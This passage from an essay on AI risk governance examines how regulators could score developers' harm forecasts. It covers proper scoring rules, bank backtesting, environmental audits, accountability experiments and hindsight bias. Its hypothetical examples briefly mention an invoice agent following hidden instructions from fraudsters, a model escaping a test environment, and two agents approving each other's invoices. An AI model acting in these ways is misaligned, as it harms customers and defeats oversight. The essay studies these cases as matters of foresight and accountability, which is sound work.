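Here *f* is the stated probability of an outcome, and *o* is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. If A gives a 75% chance that somebody will try to defraud a customer through the agent within a month, and somebody does, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 2, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. Some papers, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), count only one of the two outcomes, which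 halves every score.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events that she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose two products out of ten turn out to cause a loss. A forecaster who gave all ten a 20% chance was perfectly calibrated, but he gave buyers no help in choosing between them. A second forecaster gave 50% to four products, including the two bad ones, and 0% to the other six. She was also perfectly calibrated, but her average Brier score is 0.20 and his is 0.32, where lower is better.

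A developer might try to improve its score by writing down a lower probability than its staff believe. With the Brier score, it should expect this to backfire. If the staff believe the probability is *q* and write *p*, the score they should expect is

2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Staff can't change the second part, and the first part is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Staff who believe 10% and write 2% should expect a penalty of 0.193, against 0.180 if they write 10%. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Many simple rules lack it. If a regulator set the penalty equal to the distance between forecast and result, staff who believed 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for writing 10% and only 0.10 for writing 0%, so they would do best to write 0%. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Gneiting and Raftery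 (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that proper rules also encourage careful work, because a better-informed forecaster can expect a better score.

This assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. A's staff would lose 0.013 points by writing 2%, but the lower figure might help them get the release approved. A regulator would have to attach large enough consequences to the score to outweigh that benefit.

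The Brier score is also insensitive to differences between small probabilities, which is a serious drawback here. If the true chance of a disaster is 2%, a developer that writes 0.1% can expect a score less than 2% worse than one that honestly writes 2%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the same understatement makes the expected penalty about 42% larger, and a developer that writes 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A regulator should therefore choose a rule that suits rare, severe events and announce it before seeing any forecasts.

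### Too few disasters to count

Suppose every release of a frontier model carries a 5% chance of a serious incident. The chance that twenty releases pass without one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the risk is 1% per release, the chance is 82%. The last column of the table gives the number of releases in a row that a forum would have to see without an incident for the chance of such a run to fall below 5%.

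| True risk per release | Chance that 20 releases pass without an incident | Clean releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A developer that claims a 1% risk of harm per release when the true risk is 5% will get through twenty releases without harm more than a third of the time. If a forum initially considered the two figures equally likely, twenty clean releases would make it only about 70% confident in the lower one, which is a weak basis for praising the developer. Ruling out 5% takes 59 clean releases, or almost five years for a company that releases monthly. Even this assumes that the risk stays constant, but each model can do more than the last and reaches different users.

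An incident is stronger evidence than a year without one, but a single incident still leaves a lot of doubt. The customer's loss is five times as likely if A's true risk was 10% as if it was 2%. A forum that was 90% sure of the lower figure beforehand should still be 64% sure of it afterwards.

Combining many companies' forecasts helps with common products. Suppose 500 firms sell similar invoice agents, and each forecasts a 2% chance that at least one of its customers will suffer a particular loss within a year. If the forecasts are accurate, about ten firms should have such a customer. Thirty would suggest that the industry had underestimated the risk, although a single new method of fraud could have affected many firms at once. The total would not show which firms had forecast badly. The method is of little use for frontier models because only a handful of companies build them.

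### How regulators test banks' forecasts

Banks that use their own models to measure trading risk make a new forecast every day. The forecast, called value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank's trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, supervisors compare these forecasts with the results of the past 250 trading days, a process called backtesting. An accurate model should produce two or three "exceptions" in that time, meaning days when the loss was larger than the forecast. Supervisors then multiply the capital requirement calculated with the model by a factor that depends on the number of exceptions.

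| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | More capital |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | More capital, or a ban on using the model |

The bank must explain every exception in writing. A day on which it cannot produce a forecast or a result also counts as an exception. AI regulators could likewise treat an empty field in a prediction record as a failed forecast, so that Developer B could not protect its score by leaving it blank.

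Even 250 forecasts leave a good deal of doubt about whether a model is accurate. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that if supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models. They would also accept 12.8% of models whose exceptions are three times as frequent as they should be, and 44% of those whose exceptions are twice as frequent. No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. The committee therefore created the amber zone for results that could come from a good model or a bad one, and supervisors should ask the bank for more information about them. An AI regulator with far fewer forecasts would have even more reason to respond to a poor score by asking questions.

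The committee published the first version of this test in January 1996, in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required banks to repeat the count every quarter. Countries are adopting the current version at different speeds. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the new EU rules on trading risk apply from 1 January 2027, Britain expects to apply the part on banks' own models from 2028, and American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 with no starting date.

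The same document would suspend for three years the consequences of a companion test, which checks whether a bank's risk model leaves out things that affect its profits. Some trading desks have failed this test even though their models may have been sound. In August, the EU's banking authority noted that the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the change (EBA, 2026). Bank risk modelling has daily data and thirty years of practice, but people in the field still disagree about which failures reveal a bad model.

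Good scores on ordinary days are also weak evidence of how well someone can predict disasters. Backtesting was more than a decade old by the 2008 financial crisis, when, according to the Commission, banks had too little capital to absorb their trading losses. A year of normal trading contains hardly any information about a crash, and the number of exceptions doesn't reflect how large the losses were. An AI developer could likewise predict everyday fraud very accurately but have no idea how likely its next model is to escape from a test environment.

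### When a warning prevents the harm

A forecast can look wrong because somebody acted on it. Suppose A's testers discover a flaw and forecast a 60% chance that criminals will use it to steal from a customer. A repairs the flaw the same day and nothing happens. The forecast scores 0.72, which is worse than the 0.5 the testers would have scored by saying 50%. If their pay depended on the score, they would do better to understate the danger or leave the flaw unrepaired.

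Bank supervisors face a version of this problem, since a trader who expects a loss can sell before it happens. They require each bank to calculate both its actual profit or loss for each day and what it would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The supervisor counts the days when the loss exceeded the bank's forecast on each measure and uses the higher total, so a bank can't hide a poor forecast by selling quickly.

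A could do something similar by keeping a copy of the unrepaired agent in a closed test environment and attacking it. A could also split the forecast in two, writing "60% if we leave the flaw, 2% if we repair it", and the regulator would compare only the second figure with what happened to customers. Canadian environmental law made a comparable distinction in 1992. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* explains that the people who design follow-up programmes have to consider both whether the predictions were accurate and whether the measures against harm worked.

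The copy would show that criminals could have fooled the agent, but not that any would have tried. Records of blocked attempts provide some of the missing evidence. If the payment cap stops eleven fraudulent transfers in the first year, A was right to expect attacks even though no customer lost much. For slower harms, there may be no comparable evidence. A company that redesigns a chatbot because it fears users will become dependent on it can't ethically give the old version to lonely people to test whether the fear was justified. And if a company decides not to release a model because of a forecast, nobody will learn how accurate the forecast was.

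### What auditors found in environmental forecasts

Companies that want to build mines, roads or power stations often have to predict the environmental effects before they get permission. Like AI developers, they have an interest in a reassuring forecast. Researchers have occasionally compared the predictions with the actual effects.

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, reported the first nationwide audit. He had to pick out the testable predictions from many vague statements. The predictions that gave numbers were 44% accurate on average. Their accuracy averaged 53% where the actual impact was as bad as predicted or milder, but only 33% where it was worse, which is when the public most needed accurate predictions.

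*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors judged 383 of them accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They couldn't check the other 377 (44%), mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the timing of the predicted effect prevented it. So they confirmed 44% of all the predictions. The figure usually cited is 79%, which counts only the predictions they could check.

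American auditors ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they followed up 239 forecasts from 29 environmental statements. Only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. A scheme that drops uncheckable forecasts, or counts them as accurate, therefore rewards vagueness. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that reports still avoid admitting uncertainty, partly because their writers want to appear confident and avoid being challenged. Scoring uncheckable forecasts as failures would remove the incentive to be vague.

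Developers of mines also predict benefits, and these forecasts can be just as poor. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) checked three coal mines in British Columbia that regulators had approved in the habitat of endangered caribou. The mines delivered 59% of the promised jobs and 34% of the promised corporate tax revenue. Three mines are a tiny sample, but an AI regulator could easily copy the audit. When a developer argues that a model's benefits justify its risks, the regulator can record the claimed benefits and later check whether they appeared. Results on sales or productivity arrive within months, long before anyone can judge a forecast of catastrophe.

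### Harms nobody listed

The Brier score covers only the events on the list. If a developer never thought of a harm, it didn't assign it a probability, so the score doesn't change when the harm occurs. A regulator can partly address this by checking whether the developer's record included each kind of serious incident that occurred in the year after release, and what probability the developer gave it.

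The environmental audits are fairly encouraging here. The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, and EIANZ says that assessors rarely miss an impact, though they often misjudge its size. But new quarries and roads resemble earlier ones. The makers of a new kind of AI agent have fewer precedents, so their lists of predicted impacts probably have more gaps.

Developers could game this comparison by listing every imaginable harm. Requiring a probability for each entry limits this. A developer that lists 200 harms at 10% each has predicted that about twenty will occur, and its estimates will look too high if only three do. If it instead gives each harm 0.1%, it will be on record as having considered each of those three very unlikely. The record could also include a general entry, such as "a serious incident of a kind not listed here, 15%". Over many releases, a regulator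 could check whether such incidents are more common than developers expect.

A vague entry such as "misuse by criminals" matches a great many incidents, so whoever decides whether an incident matches an entry should not work for the developer, and ideally shouldn't know whose record it is. The comparison also depends on who reports incidents. A company that monitors its product closely will find more of them than one that doesn't, so counting incidents without checking how closely each company monitors would favour the careless company.

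### Easy questions

A developer that chooses its own questions can make its average score look very good. Suppose it gives each of 95 trivial harms a 1% chance, and none occurs. It also gives each of five serious harms a 2% chance, and one occurs. Its average Brier score is 0.02 over all 100 forecasts, which looks close to perfect, but 0.38 over the five serious ones.

A regulator that sets some of the questions itself can also compare forecasters on the same ones. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as the standard way to compare two forecasters. Each gives a probability for every event, and the one with the lower average score is better. An unusually hard or easy set of questions then affects both alike. A developer could be compared with a rival company, a panel of outsiders or a simple rule such as "the same rate as last year".

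Outsiders usually know less about a system than its developer does, so a developer whose forecasts are no more accurate than theirs should explain why. But developers of different products forecast different events. The maker of a recipe assistant may score better than the maker of an invoice agent only because recipes are safer.

### Scoring the steps before the harm

Regulators can score the assumptions behind the forecast without waiting for a disaster. Some steps in A's risk model happen often, such as an employee confirming a new payee. A assumed that employees would confirm 40% of fraudulent payees. If they confirmed all of them, the model would give 5%, which is the dissenting tester's overall estimate.

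Suppose A now sends 200 fake payees to its customers' staff as a drill, with the customers' consent, and the staff confirm 160. A's forecast of 40% has an average Brier score of 0.64. The tester's implied forecast of 100% scores 0.40, so the tester was closer, although both were wrong. A has learned within weeks that its 2% estimate should be 4%, without any real losses.

The developer of a frontier model could predict how well the model will do on a test of hacking skill, how many users will try to get help with cyberattacks each month, and which types of incident will account for most complaints. The EU Code also requires a similar forecast of when a company will have a model in the next risk tier. Each of these predictions can be checked within a year or so, and together they would show whether a company understands its own products.

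Accuracy on near-term questions can't show whether a developer is right about catastrophe. The best illustration is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters" who had proved their accuracy on earlier questions, answered questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, reports that superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well on these overall.

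The two groups nevertheless disagreed widely about the largest risk. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups had equally good short-term records, so those records can't show which group to believe.

The tournament also compared predictions about AI itself with what happened. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances in AI that later occurred, and specialists 24.6%. This comparison includes only things that happened, which favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. A fair score would also count the advances that the forecasters expected but that never came. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a panel of outsiders as the standard for developers, since a developer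 could have beaten this panel on AI progress and still given probabilities that were far too low.

### The measurements behind AI forecasts

Scoring a forecast about a model's abilities requires a stable way to measure them. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked in August whether the public record provides one. He searched data on 62 AI systems for those with both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a time horizon from METR. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Forecasters would need both figures to predict how abilities grow with computing power.

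Only seven of the 62 systems had both a figure for computing power and a measurement by METR. Companies that keep their models' weights private had mostly not disclosed the computing power, and none of the private models in the sample from 2026 had a figure. The models with published weights all had one, but METR had not measured any of them. The gaps in the data therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose, and a forecaster can't treat them as random.

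The tests also change. METR revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the results of seven systems on both versions. If one system's horizon was four times as long as another's on the old test, it would be about 5.3 times as long on the new one, with a plausible range from 4.1 to 6.9. A developer that correctly predicted a fourfold improvement on the old test would therefore appear to have underestimated progress if the regulator scored the prediction on the new one. Costa calculates that researchers would need about 31 systems tested on both versions to detect a distortion half that size.

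METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit (73.2%). Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible. But the 52 results are not independent confirmations, because if METR's tasks favour certain kinds of model, most of the record shares that bias.

Costa concludes that forecasting remains possible if forecasters state exactly what they are measuring. He asks them to name the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model may use, and the evidence for the trend. He also asks them to decide in advance how they will check the forecast against later results, for instance with a proper scoring rule. A company that predicts a 60% chance of a third-tier hacking model by the end of 2027 would need to name the hacking test now and keep that version available after a new one appears. Regulators would also need someone other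 than the company to run the test, because the company could otherwise make its forecast come true by testing less thoroughly.

Costa selected the audit's 62 systems himself, so the percentages don't describe all frontier models. He examined forecasts of what AI can do, not of how much harm follows, and used only public evidence. Developers know how much computing power they used and have their own test results, so they may be able to make and check forecasts that outsiders can't. A regulator that can demand those records could score developers on questions for which there is too little public evidence.

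## Does being held accountable improve foresight?

A regulator that scores forecasts would hope that expecting a score makes developers forecast better. Psychologists have run many experiments on the effects of accountability, and Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) counted 266 up to 2016. The results are mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran some of the best-known experiments, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

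### The laboratory case for judging process

In 1996 the psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published experiments in which people judged the attitudes of others and said how likely their answers were to be right. Some subjects expected an interviewer to ask how they had reached their judgements (process accountability). Others could earn a bonus for being right but had no interview (outcome accountability). Process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities.

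This became the usual view. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes other experiments in which people who had to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that judging people only on results stresses them without helping them do better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared this to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

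Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred, so their safest choice was to think carefully and consider every side. Employees usually know what their managers prefer, and can defend themselves by following an approved method even if it is bad. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to the people they interviewed than to those they only paid, which could explain part of the difference.

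Later experiments suggest that the advantage of process accountability is smaller than it first appeared. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found it only in simple tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer, and not in tasks where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Developer A's fraud estimate is the harder kind of task, because the steps in its risk model affect one another.

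Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit even in a simple task. They also ran a harder one, in which 144 people learned to judge how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. One group had to justify 20 of its 250 practice judgements, without knowing in advance which ones. That group learned no better or worse than the others, but people were less confident in the judgements they had to justify.

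Accountability can also make predictions worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who had to answer for their predictions used more of the available information, including irrelevant details that weakened the effect of the useful evidence. A developer that expects questions from a regulator might likewise let barely relevant test results influence its estimate.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

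Most of these experiments took a single session, and the experimenters already knew the right answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment on real events, part of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could change their forecasts until each question closed. Almost all had a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before.

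Everyone first took a 90-minute course in forecasting. It taught guidelines such as checking how often similar events had happened, updating forecasts when news arrived and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly divided the forecasters into three groups of just over 600 people.

- **Outcome accountability.** The researchers told these forecasters to be as accurate as possible by any method. They received a Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts, whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. They also saw their ranking.
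- **Process accountability.** These forecasters received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and reading the news stories on the site. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written explanations without seeing the probabilities. About eleven people rated each explanation.
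- **Hybrid accountability.** These forecasters received both scores, and each counted for half.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The table also includes a separate group that was accountable to nobody. The last column converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the correct answer to every yes-or-no question to get that score.

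| Group | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No accountability | 0.41 | 55% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |

The largest gap in the table, between no accountability and outcome accountability, is the least reliable because Chang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the no-accountability group. They recruited that group separately, through press coverage of earlier tournaments, and ran it on a different platform. An outcome-accountable group on that platform also scored 0.28, but they say the two groups were not well matched.

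The group without accountability also had no training and no feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because outcome-accountable forecasters who skipped the course did about as well as those who took it. The lack of feedback may have mattered more, since people can't learn from their mistakes if they never hear how their forecasts turned out. The 0.41 may partly reflect the value of feedback, which a company could get without being accountable to anyone.

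The comparison between process and outcome accountability is more trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to those groups. But among individual forecasters, the difference between the groups was small, and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. The outcome group also had clearer and faster feedback. Process-accountable forecasters didn't know the exact formula for their score, and for the first three months they saw examples of good explanations instead of ratings of their own explanations.

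Chang and colleagues had thought that process accountability might work better at first, but individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the early questions. The outcome group was more accurate on the later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group all year.

### Better explanations

Process accountability did help forecasters teach one another. In one example, a forecaster gave a 15% chance that anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria by March 2015, and listed the military, economic and political obstacles. A reader who had said 30% lowered her forecast to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the explanation made her forecast more accurate.

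When people read an explanation from the process group, they revised their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of all revisions were improvements, and the average improvement was similar whichever group the explanation came from. A thousand readings would therefore lead to about 90 improved forecasts with explanations from the process group, and about 70 with explanations from the outcome group.

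However, a regulator should be careful about rewarding good explanations. Readers rated the process group's explanations as more useful, mainly because they were longer and applied more of the course's guidelines, but that group's forecasts were the least accurate of the three groups'. If a regulator graded prediction records on how convincing they were, developers might learn to write more convincing records without making better predictions.

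### Why following the rules can stop helping

Chang and colleagues suggest that process rules pass on what has worked before, which saves people from common mistakes. But a forecaster can also use the rules as an excuse, saying she did everything right because she followed them, so she has little reason to try something new when conditions change. If she is accountable for results instead, she has to keep looking for methods that work.

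Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017, *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*) tested this idea more directly by having people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. Process accountability encouraged people to follow a rule too closely, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far from it. The net benefit depended on how good the rule was, how much of the outcome was due to chance, and the group's norms.

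Developer A could make both mistakes. Suppose its rules require staff to test the agent with hidden instructions to add a new payee, but fraudsters switch to changing the bank details of existing suppliers. Staff who answer only for following the rules may keep running the old test and still pass every inspection. If they answer only for results, they may abandon a sound method after one fraud succeeds through bad luck.

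The tournament doesn't prove that excessive conformity held the process group back. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, so the guidelines were probably not the problem. Forecasters in the process group may instead have spent time polishing their explanations when they could have been working on their forecasts.

### How much of this applies to AI developers?

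The tournament's forecasters had nothing to gain from a false forecast, whereas an AI company may earn millions by releasing a product a month earlier. Companies have manipulated simpler measures than a forecasting score. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. A developer under pressure to forecast well could similarly delay the reports that would count against it.

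Developers could also protect themselves by copying one another. Tetlock and Mellers note that mutual fund managers tend to follow the crowd because nobody can fire them all. If every frontier developer gives the same low estimate, none will look worse than its rivals when the estimate turns out to be wrong.

Forecasters inside a company also answer to their own colleagues. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, asked staff at several advertising agencies to predict how much consumers would like 12 advertisements. When they expected to justify their predictions, research and account staff relied more on market research, while creative staff relied on it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. At an AI company, it might lead safety staff to rely more on the results of attacks and sales staff to rely more on customer satisfaction,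 and make both groups more confident.

Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability works best when people respect their audience, don't know its views and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. A manager who obviously wants to release the product doesn't meet these conditions, because staff know the manager's view. An outside reviewer could meet them if staff wrote their forecasts before the company announced a release date.

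Slow feedback is an even bigger obstacle. The tournament settled more than 130 questions in ten months, while Developer A gets one result a year from its fraud forecast, most likely that nothing happened. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn. They consider the results most relevant to moderately uncertain events, such as those one or two years away. An AI catastrophe is rarer than such events, and no developer can learn to predict it by trial and error.

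The tournament's organisers chose the questions, so forecasters also didn't have to search for unlisted harms, which is a large part of a developer's task. Developers know their own products much better than the forecasters knew North Korea, which should help them find such harms, but they also control how much effort goes into the search.

The evidence therefore somewhat supports a hybrid system, but not copying the tournament's equal weights. A regulator could give accuracy more weight for events that happen often, such as employees confirming fake payees, because staff can learn from the results within weeks. For rare disasters and the search for unknown harms, it would have to rely mainly on process. The EU Code relies on process throughout, so companies could keep following an accepted method after it has stopped working.

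### A better test

Tetlock and Mellers recommend that intelligence agencies test accountability systems in controlled field trials before relying on them. AI regulators could do the same with small companies that sell similar products, such as invoice agents. Colleagues talk to one another, so regulators would randomly assign whole companies to no accountability or to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Every company would get the same training and learn how its forecasts turned out, so that only the accountability differed. The stakes should also be real; for example, companies that did well might get a faster review of their next product.

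All the companies would answer the same forecasting questions, such as how often outside testers will fool the agent or how many customers will report a fraud within six months. Independent testers would determine the correct answers. Each company would also list the harms it expected. After a year, judges who didn't know which group the company belonged to would check which serious incidents were missing from its list.

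If accountability improved companies' scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, such a trial would need about 1,000 companies, 250 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Only a handful of companies build frontier models.

For frontier developers, a regulator could randomise the questions instead. It might give each company 60 questions and say beforehand that it will judge 20 on accuracy and 20 on method, and collect the other 20 without judging them. This would probably underestimate the effect of accountability, because staff who learned better habits on one set of questions would use them on the rest.

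## Is it fair to blame a developer for what it failed to foresee?

Accountability could improve developers' foresight and still be unfair to some of them. Critics can object that nobody can foresee everything, that disasters look predictable afterwards, that forecasters would suffer for honest mistakes, and that only large companies could afford to comply.

### Behaviour that surprises everyone

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Suppose Developer A tests a new agent for months, uses every published method, pays outsiders to attack it and finds nothing wrong. After release, two customers' agents settle a disputed bill by approving each other's invoices, which no researcher had seen an agent do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If he had no reason to expect an explosion, he may not be to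 blame. Developer A seems to be in the same position.

The best reply is that Developer A's duty was to search competently, which it could do, and not to find every danger. A doctor who orders the right scans has done her job even if she misses a tumour that no scan could show, but one who orders no scans has not done hers, even if they would have shown nothing. Likewise, Developer A is not at fault for the danger it missed, but Developer B is at fault because it never looked.

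The objection therefore depends on what counts as a competent search. For a serious harm, a forum could repeat the search by giving a preserved copy of the agent to ten independent teams that don't know what happened, with the methods and budget A had at the time. If eight teams find the flaw within two weeks, A probably searched badly. If none does, blaming A would be unfair. The test is expensive, though, and after a famous failure it may be hard to find a team that hasn't heard about it.

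Surprise is also a weaker excuse for a developer that has been surprised before. If its last three models all did something unexpected, it can't say what the fourth will do, but it can expect another surprise and release the model to fewer users first. Abungu's argument about developers who choose opaque designs relies on a similar point.

Companies often say "we can't anticipate everything". Kristian Hammond, writing for CASMI, thinks this means that they won't try to anticipate anything. The statement is true, but it is no reason to stop looking. If an agent has ten serious flaws and a short search finds six, the developer can fix six. A more reasonable version is that searching gets less productive. The first week might reveal four flaws, the second two and the third none, and at some point another week is unlikely to be worth the effort. A developer can use that argument to explain to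 a forum why it stopped after three weeks, but not why it never started. Hammond's point doesn't help a forum judge a company that looked and missed something.

### How far ahead can a developer see?

The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "technological horizon" for the limit of what people can reasonably work out about AI's effects. A possible future lies within the horizon if people can understand it from what they now know about AI, society, politics and the economy. Its AI systems must be plausible extensions of existing ones, and the world must still be much like today's. If either condition fails, there are too many possibilities to analyse.

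Lazar asks which dangers and opportunities would become more likely if AI gained a certain ability in the world as it is. He doesn't expect anyone to predict how everything will turn out. In 2025, for example, he wrote that AI agents might stall for years, match a competent person at a computer, or become far better than people. He didn't know which would happen, but he could see that capable agents might give even more power to the few technology companies that already dominate the online economy.

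Fraud through an invoice agent is well within the horizon, because fraudsters, invoices and agents that obey hidden instructions all already exist. It would be unfair to expect B to predict how its agent will affect an economy decades from now in which agents trade mostly with one another. But the horizon concerns kinds of danger, and a model can still do something tomorrow that nobody expected. A forum would therefore use the horizon to decide how far ahead a developer should have looked, and the standard of competent search to decide how hard it should have looked.

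It is unclear whose knowledge should determine what counts as foreseeable. A frontier developer has unreleased models and private test results, so it can foresee more than the public can. A forum should judge the developer by what it could have known, because a standard based on public knowledge would let it avoid blame by keeping its evidence secret.

The other is what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society and whose abilities are hard to anticipate in detail. He suspects that it lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble present systems and come from the same companies, but he accepts that experts reasonably disagree. By his own definition, such an AI would change the conditions that people must hold roughly constant to see ahead, so the horizon is least clear for the largest harms. He suggests tracing how the changes would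 develop from today's institutions. He admits that this is risky, but if AI will affect everything, he thinks it would be riskier still to hold the rest of the world constant and vary only what AI can do.

Lazar's most cautious method avoids some of this difficulty by starting from what a company says it wants to build. If the stated goal is superintelligence, critics can ask how the company expects people to keep democratic control over it. The company can hardly call the question too speculative, since it chose the goal.

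### Judging a forecast after the harm

Forums often examine a forecast because something has gone wrong, and by then the harm may look obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups was given a different one of four possible outcomes, so the sentence was true for only one group. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

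Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

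In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told. In the third, 94 students who knew the outcome guessed how students who didn't know it had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. The third task is close to a forum's, since a forum has to work out how a risk looked to a developer that didn't know what would happen.

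FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the second experiment. The successful attempt, with 890 people, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a combined effect of only 0.12. The other failure's result is worded almost identically, so the two may not be independent. The bias may therefore be weaker than the original experiments suggest, at least for short passages about events that mean little to the reader.

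The evidence from legal cases is more relevant to developers. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch for floods in winter. A flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

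One group of students heard the evidence in a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The other two groups heard almost the same evidence in a trial, in which the city had not hired an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They decided whether the city had been negligent. The judge warned one of these two groups about hindsight and told them to consider how events could have turned out differently.

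| Group | Students who thought the city needed an operator |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial after a flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most students at the trial therefore condemned a decision that three-quarters of those at the hearing would have made, and the warning made almost no difference. The experiment was small, and the students didn't discuss the case as a jury would. People may also think differently when they assign blame than when they plan. Kamin and Rachlinski add that the planners may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Even then, a developer that assessed a risk as most sensible people would have beforehand could lose in court.

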